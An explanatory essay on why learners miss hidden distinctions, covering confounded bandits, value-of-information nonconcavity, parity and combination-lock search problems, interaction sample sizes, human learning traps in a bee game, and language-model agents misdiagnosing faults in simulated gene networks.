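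Suppose a freight planner bets on whether the next shipment on a route will be late. The chance is 80% if the last one was late and 20% if it was on time, and the two situations are equally common. If she remembers the last shipment, she wins 80% of her bets. If she has forgotten it, she must bet the same way in both situations, or toss the same coin, and she wins only half. Forgetting lowers her win rate by 30 of the 80 percentage points, a regret of 37.5%.

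In general, suppose two histories put the probability of an event on opposite sides of one half, at least γ away from it. If a fraction q of the agent's tests involve such a pair, merged in its memory, together with a bet that exposes the difference, then

average regret ≥ q × 2γ/(1 + 2γ)

For the planner, γ is 0.3. If a tenth of her tests are of this kind, her average regret is at least 3.75%. An observer who measured a lower regret could conclude that she was merging such histories in less than a tenth of her tests. The theorem also holds for agents that are not optimal or that choose at random.

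Nayebi also shows that two very different agents must sort histories into the same groups if both have almost no regret on the same tests and neither remembers more than the tests require, though they may label the groups differently. No such result can guarantee that an agent keeps a distinction its tests don't involve, so good performance is evidence only about the distinctions that mattered in those tests.

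Low regret is also no evidence about distinctions that the sensors miss, because Nayebi compares the agent with the best bet anyone could make from the same history. A doctor who treats each patient once, and bets correctly on the 60% cure rate, has zero regret by this measure. She still cures 30 fewer patients per hundred than a doctor who can test for each patient's type.

### The casino

In the split world, doctors assign the drugs independently of type. But a hidden difference can also influence the agent's choices. Statisticians call a hidden cause of both the choice and the outcome an *unobserved confounder*. The choices then contain information about the unmeasured difference. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a casino that has two slot machines, M1 and M2.

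The casino has discovered that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know this. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The casino programs the machines to respond to both:

| Situation | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 | Player's natural choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | 10% | 50% | M1 |
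| Sober, lights blinking | 50% | 10% | M2 |
| Drunk, lights off | 40% | 20% | M2 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 20% | 40% | M1 |

In ordinary play, players win 15% of the time on M1, the average of 10% and 20%, and also 15% of the time on M2. To check that the machines pay out at least 30% of the time, as the law requires, inspectors recruit players and send each to a machine at random. The machine a player uses then no longer depends on the situation, and players win 30% of the time on both machines. Neither record gives a reason to prefer one machine.

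However, the difference between 15% and 30% shows that the players' choices are related to their chances of winning. Players about to choose M1 are either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. They would win 15% of the time on M1 and 45% on M2, where 45% is the average of 50% and 40%. Players about to choose M2 would win 15% of the time on M2 and 45% on M1. Every player should therefore switch to the other machine, which triples the win rate they would get by following their original choice.

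Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a general rule. A standard algorithm looks for the action a with the highest average reward when something other than the player's inclination sets the choice, written E(Y | do(a)). Their rule is to choose the action with the highest E(Yₐ | x), the average reward that players who were about to choose x would get if they took action a.

A player who ignores intention wins 15 fewer times per hundred plays, according to the loss formula, because the best single machine wins 30% of the time and the rule based on intention wins 45%. Each intention still merges a sober situation with a drunk one, but the same machine is best in both, so a player who follows the rule does as well as someone who could see both the drunkenness and the lights.

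In the simulations of 1,000 plays, ordinary Thompson sampling, an algorithm that tries each machine in proportion to its estimated chance of being the best, won about 150 fewer times than a player who knew everything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) confirms that this loss grows in proportion to the number of plays. Recording the player's intention as well accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the loss to about 11. A version that started from the natural-play record and favored the machine that looked better early on reduced it to about 1.

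The exact ties in the casino's two records are contrived, but the problem doesn't depend on them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which retells the story, calls the situation far from contrived. Bareinboim and colleagues also tested a second set of payouts, which produces no ties. In that version, natural play wins 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, while random assignment wins 35% and 37.5%. M1 looks better in the first record and M2 in the second, yet players should again do the opposite of what they intended. This wins 45% of the time, more than always playing either machine.

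An agent's intention can also be a sign that it should act as intended. In the earlier example, some doctors have enough idea of a patient's type to give 70% of each type its better drug. Among the patients they intend to give A, A would cure 72% and B only 48%. A randomised trial would not show this difference, and the doctors would do harm if they chose drugs by coin toss instead of using their judgment. If they had no idea of type, sorting patients by the drug they intended to give would reveal nothing.

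### What the method needs

The casino method works only if the agent's inclination depends on the hidden cause and someone can record that inclination before the agent acts on it. Bareinboim and colleagues suggest interrupting players just before they play, noting which machine each was going to use, and then assigning machines at random within each group of players who had chosen the same one. The inspectors' trial differed because it did not take into account what the players wanted. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) shows how easily the standard approach leaves out the agent's inclination, since it models every action as an intervention that sets the choice.

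With only two machines, arithmetic can replace the new experiment. Half of all players are about to choose M1, so the inspectors' 30% for M2 is the average of the 15% that M2 pays to players who wanted it and an unknown rate for those who didn't. The unknown rate is therefore 45%. The calculation requires both records and the share of players who prefer each machine. With three machines, each equation contains two unknown rates, which can't be calculated without further assumptions.

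The interruption must not change anything important. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) gives the example of a computer in a car's steering wheel that senses which way the driver is about to turn and sometimes turns the other way. This shows what the other turn would have done only if the computer reads the driver's decision accurately and road conditions stay the same during the moment it takes to intervene. In the casino, players' intentions also stop carrying the same information once they learn the rule and begin to want the other machine.

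Someone must also be allowed to overrule the patient's or doctor's choice. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that this is often impossible or unethical, and proposes using data that clinics often already have on whether patients took their assigned treatment. These data only partly reveal the hidden differences between patients, but using them doesn't require anyone to act against a doctor's judgment.

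### The purple rats

An experiment can also fail where a simple measurement would succeed. The blog post *When Observation Beats Experiment* describes a hypothetical strain of purple rats whose color researchers suspect comes from a chemical, X. Suppressing X in the purple rats removes the color, and making ordinary rats produce X turns them purple. It seems obvious from these results that X explains the color.

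But rats make the purple pigment from X and another chemical, Y, and they turn purple when the amount of pigment passes a threshold. Suppose the amount is X times Y and the threshold is 2. Ordinary rats have one unit of each chemical. The purple strain may have four units of X and one of Y, or one of X and four of Y. Removing nearly all the X makes either kind of purple rat lose its color, and giving an ordinary rat four units of X turns it purple. Both experiments would give the same results whichever chemical is unusually high in the strain, but measuring X in a few purple rats would show which one it is.

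Whether the difference matters depends on the researchers' goal. Suppressing X removes the color in both cases, but to find the gene that made the strain purple, they need to know which chemical to trace.

The post argues that experiments are good for learning how a system works, but observation is needed to find out what state a particular system is in. Its motivating case was research on aging, where an experiment may show that adding a chemical makes animals age faster, but the chemical plays no part in normal aging if its level hardly changes as animals grow old.

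A commenter replied that a more delicate experiment might have been enough. In the numerical example, removing exactly one unit of X leaves the high-X rats purple but makes the high-Y rats colorless. The post's author agreed that this could work but considered it an indirect and error-prone way to learn what a measurement shows directly. The result also depends on how X and Y produce the pigment. If each produced it separately, suppressing X would not affect a rat with high Y, and even the crude experiment would have told the two explanations apart.

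Whether observation or experiment works better depends on which hypotheses the agent has to tell apart. With Yu's demonstrator, who matched each action to a hidden coin, random actions would expose a difference that watching could not. With the rats, a measurement separates hypotheses that the obvious experiments can't. In the casino, the natural record and the random one each show a tie, so an investigator has to combine them or run a third procedure that records what players intended.

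## Why an undiscovered distinction is hard to find

The casino method relies on someone knowing what to ask the players, and usually nobody does. An agent that suspects it is missing something can still search, by measuring one more feature or running one more test and keeping whatever improves its choices. It can't look for a possibility that it has no way to represent, and people often overlook patterns in features they already record. Even an attentive agent with a full list of features and tests may fail, because the steps that lead to the distinction can look useless when judged one at a time.

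### Evidence too weak to change the choice

Suppose drug A is right for 90% of patients and drug B for the other 10%. The doctor can ask a question about symptoms, and the answer points to the right drug 80% of the time, whichever drug that is. Out of a thousand patients, the answer points to B for 80 of the 100 who need B and for 180 of the 900 who need A. A patient whose answer points to B has only a 31% chance of needing it, so the doctor still prescribes A. She prescribes A whatever the answer is, so asking the question does not improve her treatment decisions.

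Suppose she has a second question, just as accurate, whose errors are independent of the first one's. Both answers point to B for 64 of the patients who need B and for 36 of those who need A. These hundred patients have a 64% chance of needing B, so she should switch them to B. She gains 64 correct choices and loses 36, which raises her chance of being right from 0.9 to 0.928. A doctor who evaluates one question at a time misses this improvement, because the first question has no value by itself.

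A third, fourth and fifth question would add 16, 13 and 10 correct choices per thousand patients, so the value of evidence here starts at zero, jumps, and then tapers off. Economists call this a nonconcavity in the value of information. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that it arises under quite mild-looking conditions, which Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate and extend. Imagine a dial that controls how informative a signal is, with zero meaning no information, and finitely many states of the world and possible signals. The theorem needs two conditions:

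- The probability of each signal changes smoothly as the dial leaves zero.
- The agent has a best decision rule that changes continuously as the dial leaves zero, and that prescribes the same action after every signal at zero.

The signal's value then has a slope of zero at the dial's starting point. If the signal is worth anything at a higher setting, its value must grow faster somewhere between the two settings.

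The second condition fails for an undecided agent. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information has value exactly when it can lead the agent to a belief at which an action that was best before no longer is. The doctor's belief that a patient needs B has to rise from 10% to above 50% before she changes her treatment. If she had started at 50%, a question that was right only 51% of the time would have raised her success rate by a percentage point. Weak evidence is therefore worthless mainly to agents that strongly favor one action, as agents that have missed a distinction often do.

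Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, objects that the result depends on how we measure the amount of information. If he measures it by how far the evidence moves beliefs on average, and lets the agent choose the most useful evidence of each amount, even a small amount always has positive value. For example, one symptom question supplies about 0.105 bits per patient, by the standard entropy measure. A test that reveals the right drug for 22% of patients and shows nothing for the rest supplies the same amount, but it yields 22 more correct choices per thousand patients, while the symptom question yields none.

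This helps a doctor who can replace many weak questions with a few decisive tests, but someone looking for an unknown distinction usually can't choose what form the evidence takes. Whitmeyer also considers the opposite extreme, in which each amount of information arrives in its least useful form. In that case, if there are finitely many actions, small amounts of information are worthless from almost any starting belief.

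There is no general rule for how much a first test is worth. Chade and Schlee give an example in which each further observation is worth more than the last, even though the first already has some value. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, argue that positive results must be limited to certain kinds of decisions.

The remedy is to evaluate tests in groups. The usual formula for the value of information gives the right answer if the doctor applies it to a whole plan, such as asking the second question only when the first answer points to B. She then asks an average of 1.26 questions per patient and still gains 28 correct choices per thousand. The same idea applies when an agent divides measurements among several options. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, found that an agent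 choosing among many identical-looking alternatives often does better to ignore some than to measure all of them a little.

### Features that matter only together

Suppose that in the split world, where the right drug cures 90% of patients and the wrong one 30%, a patient's type depends on three of the twenty yes-or-no features in the medical file. Each feature is present in half of patients, independently of the others. Patients with an odd number of the three features are type 1, and those with an even number are type 2. A number's *parity* is whether it is odd or even.

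Suppose the doctor looks only at patients who have one of the three features. The other two features are as likely to give an odd total as an even one, so half of these patients are type 1 and each drug cures 60% of them. If she selects patients by two of the features, the third still decides the type, and again each drug cures 60%. She can check all 20 features and all 190 pairs without finding anything, although her files contain everything she needs. Only the right triple separates the two types, and there are 1,140 triples to try.

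She doesn't need many patients to recognize the right triple. For each triple, she can work out which drug the parity rule would recommend, then compare patients who happened to get that drug with patients who got the other. For the right triple, the cure rates are 90% and 30%. With a hundred patients, that gap is about six standard errors, and chance would rarely give any of the wrong triples a gap of more than four.

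A computer can check 1,140 triples in an instant, but a thousand features give 166 million triples and about 8 trillion sets of five. The doctor also has to think of parity, which is one of 256 ways to assign two drugs to the eight combinations of three features. She could avoid guessing the rule by comparing the drugs separately within each combination, but she would then need more patients.

Single features give no hint in this example because the features are independent and evenly split. Suppose instead that 60% of patients have each feature. Drug A then cures 61.2% of patients who have a given relevant feature and 58.8% of those who don't, but the doctor would need about 14,000 patients on drug A to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Searching one feature at a time therefore takes less computation but far more data than searching triples. Knowing how the drugs work may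 help more than either search, because if only six features could plausibly matter, only 20 triples remain.

### Choices that work only in sequence

A doctor might have to choose among four options at each of ten stages of a treatment, which makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. If only one sequence works and all the others fail in the same way, the problem is a *combination lock*, a term from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. Researchers use such problems to prove lower bounds, which are limits no learning algorithm can beat.

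Suppose each of the 1,048,576 sequences is equally likely to be the right one, and a failure reveals only that the sequence tried was wrong. After trying n different sequences in any order, the agent has an n/1,048,576 chance of having found the right one. It needs 524,288 attempts for an even chance, and each extra stage multiplies that number by four. If the right sequence merely succeeds more often than the others, the agent must also repeat its attempts, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference in success rates.

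The bound no longer holds if the agent can see its progress. Suppose a wrong choice ends the attempt at once, so the agent knows which stage it got wrong. It can then repeat the choices that worked and try a new option at the next stage. It makes at most three mistakes per stage, or 30 in all, and succeeds by the 31st attempt. An agent that chooses at random still needs about a million attempts on average, because it doesn't use what it has learned about the earlier stages. Random exploration failed in a similar way in Murjani and Patel's long corridor.

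Other kinds of structure also shrink the search. If success depends only on how many times each option appears, and not on the order, there are 286 possibilities instead of a million. If someone can set up the situation just before the last stage, the agent can find the last choice in a few attempts and work backward. If the right sequence always succeeds, one recorded success by an expert makes the search unnecessary. In the medical example, a blood marker that improved after each correct stage would be enough to guide the search. Without a sign like that, the doctor can't tell whether a failed attempt went wrong at the first stage or the last.

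### Cases that hardly ever occur

If one patient in a thousand has an unusual type, the chance of seeing none among 1,000 patients is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Among 3,000 patients it is about 5%. A doctor who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least five with the unusual type would need roughly 9,150 patients.

She may see these patients without noticing anything unusual. Suppose A cures 90% of ordinary patients and 30% of the rare type. Because so few patients are of the rare type, the overall cure rate falls only from 90% to 89.94%. Even if she knew that the rate should be exactly 90%, she would need about two million patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall.

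The doctor is more likely to find the rare type if she examines patients for whom drug A failed. Drug A fails in 70% of patients of the rare type and 10% of everyone else, so the rare type makes up about 0.7% of failures, seven times its share of all patients. If she closely examines 1,000 patients for whom A failed, her chance of missing the rare type entirely is about 0.1%, compared with 37% for 1,000 patients chosen at random. About 10,000 patients have to be treated to produce 1,000 failures, but she has to examine only the failures. She also has to know what to look for.

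Searching for an undiscovered distinction often isn't worthwhile. With the two drugs, testing for type was worthwhile only when the rarer type made up more than about 8% of patients. For a type this rare, and with the same burden of testing, it is worthwhile only when one wrong choice for a patient of that type is at least as bad as failing to cure fifty people. That may be true if the drug kills these patients, but not if it only works less well for them.

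### Sample sizes for differences between groups

When the doctor has a feature to check, she needs to know whether a treatment works differently in patients who have it. Statisticians call such a difference an *interaction* and the average effect over everyone the *main effect*. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Andrew Gelman (2018) derives the figure of 16 by comparing how precisely a trial can measure each.

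Suppose half of N patients receive the treatment, and each half contains equal numbers from groups a and b. Outcomes for patients with the same treatment and group have standard deviation σ. The main effect compares two averages of N/2 patients each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect in group a minus the effect in group b. It involves four averages of N/4 patients each, so its standard error is

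√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the estimated interaction is twice that of the main effect, and halving it takes four times as many patients. Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, the treatment might improve a score by 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, for an average of 20 and a difference of 10. Measuring an effect half as large with the same relative precision takes another factor of four, so estimating the interaction takes sixteen times as many patients as estimating the main effect.

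A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. When the estimate of the interaction is statistically significant, it is on average more than three times too large. Gelman concludes that researchers should accept a lot of uncertainty about interactions instead of searching for significant ones.

Readers questioned the assumption about size, and Gelman agreed that it depends on the application. In a 2023 follow-up under the same title, he shows that if the effects in the two groups are 30 and 10, the interaction needs four times the sample that the main effect needs, and if they are 40 and 0, it needs the same sample. The blog Data Colada covers the sample needed to show that an effect found in one group is smaller in another. If the effect is 70% smaller, an experiment with 100 people needs a follow-up with 800.

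Gelman's assumption doesn't hold for the two drugs. Drug A beats B by 60 percentage points in type 1 and loses by 60 in type 2, so the main effect is zero and the interaction is 120 points. If the doctor recorded type, two dozen patients would usually be enough to detect the interaction. If she recorded a rough proxy that matched type only 60% of the time, the interaction would shrink to 24 points and she would need about 500 patients. Sample size is therefore a serious obstacle when groups differ slightly or the doctor measures them badly, but it doesn't explain why a large reversal would go unnoticed.

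### Experiments that make other experiments possible

To record type, the doctor may need a laboratory test that nobody has developed. Developing it teaches her nothing about any patient until the test is finished, so the work looks worthless if she judges each step by what she learns. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026, unreviewed preprint) studies this problem for programs that choose scientific experiments.

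In one formal model, a planner must answer a yes-or-no question to a given level of confidence using as few resources as possible. It always has access to a probe that uses few resources but is right only slightly more than half the time. An exact probe becomes available only after a chain of construction steps, which use resources and reveal nothing about the answer. The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ranks actions by how much information it can gain within those steps relative to the resources used. If the chain is longer than this lookahead, the planner sees no benefit in the first construction step. It therefore keeps choosing the weak probe and never gets close enough to the exact probe to take its benefit into account.

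A planner with a fixed lookahead can spend far more than necessary. If it uses a weak probe that is right 51% of the time and costs 1, it needs about 5,600 probes to become 99% confident. Two construction steps costing 3 each, followed by one exact probe, would settle the question for a total of 7. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed lookahead and any multiple, there is a problem on which the planner spends at least that multiple of the necessary cost. In a variant, the weak probe shows only whether the answer matches a second hidden fact (the parity of the two), so repeating it can't raise the planner's confidence above a fixed limit.

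They tested this on simulated circuits in which the planner had to build two tools, at 3 units each, to measure the part it was asked about. Their method adds up the units needed for the tools and compares this route with probing directly. It answered correctly in all 100 simulated worlds, using 9.2 units on average. A planner that maximized immediate information failed in all 100, after using its whole budget of 30 units on weak probes. When they made those probes informative enough, the same planner succeeded every time without building any tools.

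Looking further ahead helped only when the planner's horizon was longer than the chain of tools. A planner with a horizon of four steps succeeded with chains of up to three tools and failed with four. Complete lookahead also requires much more computation as the horizon grows. The program examined 135 possibilities at two steps and 18,661 at four.

Random exploration was not a reliable substitute. One program had a budget of 300 and acted at random a tenth of the time. It failed in all 30 runs when the probes that used little of the budget were almost uninformative. In the runs with 64 useless tools available, it built 24 tools on average, most of them useless. A general search program that simulated possible futures succeeded, but it needed 300 simulations per decision for two tools and 3,000 for five.

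Choosing one step at a time can work well. *Optimal Learning from Multiple Information Sources* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2017) identifies settings with normally distributed signals in which choosing the best next signal gives exactly the same sequence as planning ahead. Hassoon and Dredze take a second result from earlier work. If all measurements are available from the start and each adds less the more the agent already has, picking the best one each time achieves at least 63% of the highest possible value for that number of measurements. This guarantee doesn't cover the doctor's two symptom questions, because the second is worth something only after the first.

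Hassoon and Dredze built their problems to expose the failure and do not claim that real science often contains such long chains. Both their method and the search program they compared it with start with a complete list of which tools make which measurements possible. Hassoon and Dredze suggest that some actions may let an agent express a new hypothesis, just as a tool lets it make a new measurement, but they prove nothing about that case.

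## How people and language-model agents miss distinctions in experiments

Hassoon and Dredze's planners started without the tools they needed. In other experiments, people and language models often miss the distinction even though they can see every relevant feature or run every relevant test from the start, and usually have enough trials to find it.

### Friendly and dangerous bees

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied this with a game in which the player is a beekeeper who sees one cartoon bee at a time and either approaches or avoids it. Bees have two legs or six, stripes or spots, single or double wings, and antennae or none. Approaching a friendly bee earns 1 point, approaching a dangerous one loses 3, and avoiding a bee earns nothing. A bee is dangerous only if it has a particular combination of two features, such as spots and six legs, and the other two features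 don't matter.

Sixteen bees are possible, and four of them are dangerous. A player who avoids only spotted bees with six legs earns 12 points per round of 16 bees. A player who avoids all spotted bees never gets stung, but misses four friendly bees and earns only 8 points. Some players had full feedback and learned each bee's type whatever they did, while others had limited feedback and learned a bee's type only if they approached it.

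Most players with full feedback learned the two-feature rule. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that with limited feedback, about 20% learned it, about 45% settled on a one-feature rule, and the rest followed neither rule closely. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021), under 25% learned the two-feature rule. In these studies, a player counted as following a rule if at least 30 of their 32 choices in a final test without feedback fit that rule.

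An earlier experiment with 101 people gives more detail about what the players believed. Rich and Gureckis (2015) describe it in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*. After 64 learning trials, players with full feedback chose correctly on 81.5% of test trials and those with limited feedback on 71.5%. The second group might simply have guessed more often, so Rich and Gureckis measured how well each player's choices fitted the better of the two one-feature rules. The average fit was 83% with limited feedback and 74% with full feedback. (A perfect two-feature player would score 75%, because the rules disagree about only a quarter of the bees.)

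When asked which features had been useful, 23% of the limited-feedback group picked the right pair, compared with 40% of the other group. The limited-feedback group also estimated, on average, that 36% of hives held dangerous bees, compared with 28% for the other group. The true share was 25%. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

In the first 16 trials, the players with limited feedback approached more bees than the other group did, apparently because approaching was the only way to learn. They stopped exploring once they had a rule that kept them from getting stung.

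In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of early experiences matters. They recruited 456 players, used bees with three features instead of four, and told the players that some combination of features predicted danger perfectly. In the misleading order, players met dangerous bees several times before they met a bee with only the first bad feature, so that feature seemed to explain every sting. In the helpful order, they met all the friendly kinds before the first dangerous bee.

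| Feedback | Early order | Full rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Full | Misleading | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Full | Helpful | 84% | 4% | 13% |
| Limited | Random | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Limited | Misleading | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| Limited | Helpful | 54% | 29% | 17% |

With limited feedback, the misleading order doubled the share of players who ended with a one-feature rule. With full feedback, the order hardly mattered, because players soon saw the one-feature rule fail. More players found the full rule in this study than in the 2018 study, perhaps because they had fewer features to consider and knew that a combination mattered.

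### How attention and avoidance combine

Rich and Gureckis attribute the trap to how people learn categories. Suppose a player's first few stings all come from spotted bees. The player suspects that spotted bees sting, looks mainly at body pattern, and stops noticing legs. Spotted bees now seem like a single kind of bee that sometimes stings, so the player avoids them all and never finds out that the ones with two legs are friendly.

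Once the player ignores legs, avoiding every spotted bee is a sensible choice. Half of them are friendly and half are dangerous, so approaching one at random loses 1 point on average. Treating all spotted bees alike is harmful aliasing, like the doctor's pooling of two types of patient, and it lowers the player's score by 4 points per round. The belief is also self-confirming, because every bee the player approaches turns out to be friendly, as expected. Budiono and colleagues note that trapped players were typically convinced they had mastered the task.

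The trap differs from the seller's problem with the uninformative price, where an experiment cost more than it was likely to earn. With five rounds left, the player will meet 20 more spotted bees with two legs. Approaching the first one risks 3 points for a possible gain of 20, which is worthwhile if the player thinks the bee has at least a 13% chance of being friendly. But a player who has stopped looking at legs doesn't see these bees as a separate kind to test.

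Each kind of bee in the bee game always has the same effect, so this explanation doesn't depend on bad luck. Psychologists already knew of a "hot stove effect" that comes from bad luck, in which someone has one bad experience with something that is usually good and never tries it again. For example, a person might hear an unusually dull talk the first time they go to a lecture series and not return.

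Rich and Gureckis checked the explanation with a simulated learner based on ALCOVE, a standard model of how people learn categories. It stores examples and predicts the outcome for a new bee from the outcomes for similar ones. It also learns how much weight to give each feature when it judges similarity, and this is the model's version of attention. They ran it 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

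- With limited feedback and adjustable attention, it kept avoiding some friendly bees and never reached the best score.
- With full feedback and adjustable attention, it quickly reached the best score.
- With limited feedback and fixed attention, it learned more slowly but came close to the best score.
- With full feedback and fixed attention, it did poorly, because it treated too many bees like the dangerous ones.
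- With adjustable attention and the same amount of feedback as in the first condition, but on randomly chosen trials, it avoided the trap.

The most useful comparison is between the first and last conditions. The two learners received the same amount of feedback, so the amount of information can't explain why only one got stuck. The first learner's choices determined which bees it got feedback about. Selective attention helped when learners got full feedback and hurt only when feedback depended on their choices.

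A simulation can show that attention could produce the trap, but not that it does so in people. Liu and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to their players' choices and found that the misleading order concentrated attention on one feature. This is weak evidence, because a model that explains choices by attention will tend to fit one-feature choices with narrow attention. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps*, an unreviewed preprint, reports two experiments that measured attention more directly, by tracking the eye movements of 324 people in total. People who fell into the trap narrowed their gaze to a single feature. In the second experiment, the researchers varied how visually prominent the features were, and this changed how many people got trapped. Because the researchers controlled the prominence, the result supports attention as a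 cause of the trap.

Broad attention doesn't guarantee success, though. Many of Liu and colleagues' players followed neither rule consistently. According to the fitted model, they spread their attention about as widely as the players who found the full two-feature rule, but didn't learn which combinations were dangerous. With limited feedback, they finished with an average of 85 points, compared with 98 for players who followed the false one-feature rule and 123 for those who followed the two-feature rule. The one-feature rule may appeal to people partly because it works better than having no clear rule.

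Children seem less prone to such traps. Liquin and Gopnik (2021) found that children explored more and learned more than adults in an approach-avoid task. Liu and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky in which the feature that predicted the category changed without warning. Adults focused their attention early and tended to miss the change. Children who spread their attention more widely were less likely to miss it.

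### What helps people escape

Full feedback is the most reliable remedy, but outside the laboratory people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A firm that screens out applicants, for example, doesn't see how they would have performed. Rich and Gureckis therefore looked for changes to the task that would keep attention from narrowing, such as making items more distinctive so that people would be less inclined to lump them together. In their 2018 experiments, they tried several interventions that they had expected to help, but people still fell into the trap.

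More practice doesn't help much either. Budiono and colleagues gave some players a second learning phase of 64 trials, but this did not significantly reduce the number who were trapped. In their second experiment, none of the 19 trapped players who continued alone found the full rule.

Changing the early trials has had mixed results, and it has been much easier to lead people into the trap than to keep them out of it. With Liu and colleagues' helpful order, a slightly larger share of people learned the full rule than with the random order, but the difference was not statistically clear. In a replication with more abstract pictures, fewer people used a one-feature rule, but no more of them learned the full rule. Showing dangerous bees more often in the early trials didn't help either.

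Li and colleagues had more success when they reversed the payoffs in an experiment with 215 people, so that a quarter of the bees earned 3 points and the rest lost 1. With limited feedback, this raised the odds that a player used the full rule in the final test about eightfold (95% confidence interval about 3 to 24). A second experiment found that frequent losses made players less likely to fall into the trap, even when they knew how common gains and losses were. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to losses, which tend to make people pay closer attention.

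The payoffs may have helped for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on losses attracting more attention. Suppose the profitable bees in the reversed game are the spotted ones with six legs. A player who looks only at spots should approach every spotted bee, because half of them earn 3 points and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. The player then loses a point on four bees in every round and can see from these losses that the rule is incomplete. In the original game, a player with a one-feature rule avoided the bees the rule was wrong about, and so didn't see its errors.

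A trapped player can also learn from someone else. Budiono and colleagues let players watch a partner's choices but not the outcomes. A partner who knows the full rule approaches the friendly bees that the trapped player avoids, which gives the trapped player a reason to reconsider. In the first experiment, with 88 pairs of people, only seven trapped players had such a partner, and one of them escaped. The second experiment, with 184 people, used computer programs as partners. About a third of the 25 trapped players who watched a program with the full rule learned it.

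Of the 24 players who watched a partner with the other one-feature rule, only a couple escaped the trap, although that partner also approached the bees they were avoiding. But such a partner avoided bees the player knew were friendly, and so may have looked incompetent. Players also had to work out the partner's rule from a long series of choices about 16 different bees. Budiono and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of inferring other people's beliefs limits what a trapped learner can gain from watching them.

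### Hidden faults in invented gene networks

The trapped beekeeper never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) find a different failure among language-model agents in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, an unreviewed preprint. They gave the agents simulated organisms, each with three external signals, three measurable traits, and 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity. In every organism, either one gene was stuck high or low, or one signal was stuck on, which pushed at least one trait outside its healthy range.

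An agent can't see how the genes are connected, but it can raise, lower or block genes, switch signals on, and observe the effect on the three traits. It has 31 experiments, enough to test every gene once with a few left over. It must name the fault before testing a treatment, so a successful treatment can't help it revise the diagnosis. All the names are invented, so the agent can't rely on what it already knows about biology.

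The seven models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5, and stronger models have appeared since. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Opus 4.6 restored all the traits to health in every organism but found the fault in only 55%. Sonnet 4.6 also treated every organism successfully and found the fault in 35%. GPT-5.1 scored 40% on treatment and 15% on diagnosis.

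An agent that only needs to restore an organism's traits may identify the right treatment without knowing which fault is present, because a change to one gene may compensate for a fault in another. The low diagnosis scores therefore don't show that the agents chose bad treatments. The diagnosis matters when someone needs to know the cause, as the researchers with the purple rats did when they wanted to find the gene responsible for the color.

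Because Gogleva and colleagues built the organisms, they could simulate every possible fault under every available experiment. They sorted 60 organisms into three groups. In 14, only the true fault fitted the initial traits. In 39, other faults fitted too, but the available experiments could rule them out. In the remaining 7, at least one other fault would have fitted the results of every available experiment.

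The agents diagnosed 31% of cases correctly in the first group, 30% in the second and 12% in the third. The near-identical scores in the first two groups suggest that the presence of rival explanations was not the main difficulty. Lack of effort was not the main difficulty either, since models that ran more experiments than usual in a session diagnosed the case correctly 26% of the time, compared with 29% in their other sessions.

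### Separating evidence that goes unused

For 43 of the organisms, at least one experiment would have separated the true fault from a rival. The agents chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, only a little more often than the 19.2% expected from random choice. Even so, they ran at least one before giving a diagnosis in 91% of sessions on these organisms, but their diagnosis was correct in only 30% of those sessions.

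Choosing experiments at random could produce a figure close to the 91%. If a fifth of the possible experiments are separating tests, ten chosen at random will include at least one about 89% of the time. One separating test may also be too few to reach the right diagnosis. For 24 of the 39 organisms in the second group, a single experiment could rule out every rival, but for the other 15 the agent needed a different experiment for each rival.

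In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008, though none was decisive on its own. The agent ran 14 more experiments and then blamed G008 anyway. An experiment run after the agent had committed to this diagnosis gave a reading of 0.60, whereas a fault in G008 would have given 0.79. The agent's treatment worked even though its diagnosis was wrong.

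The agents were right in 71% of the 156 sessions in which they had pushed the activity of the faulty gene or signal both up and down. They were right in 4% of another 156 sessions in which they had pushed it in only one direction, and in none of the 108 sessions in which they never tested it. The same pattern held for every model.

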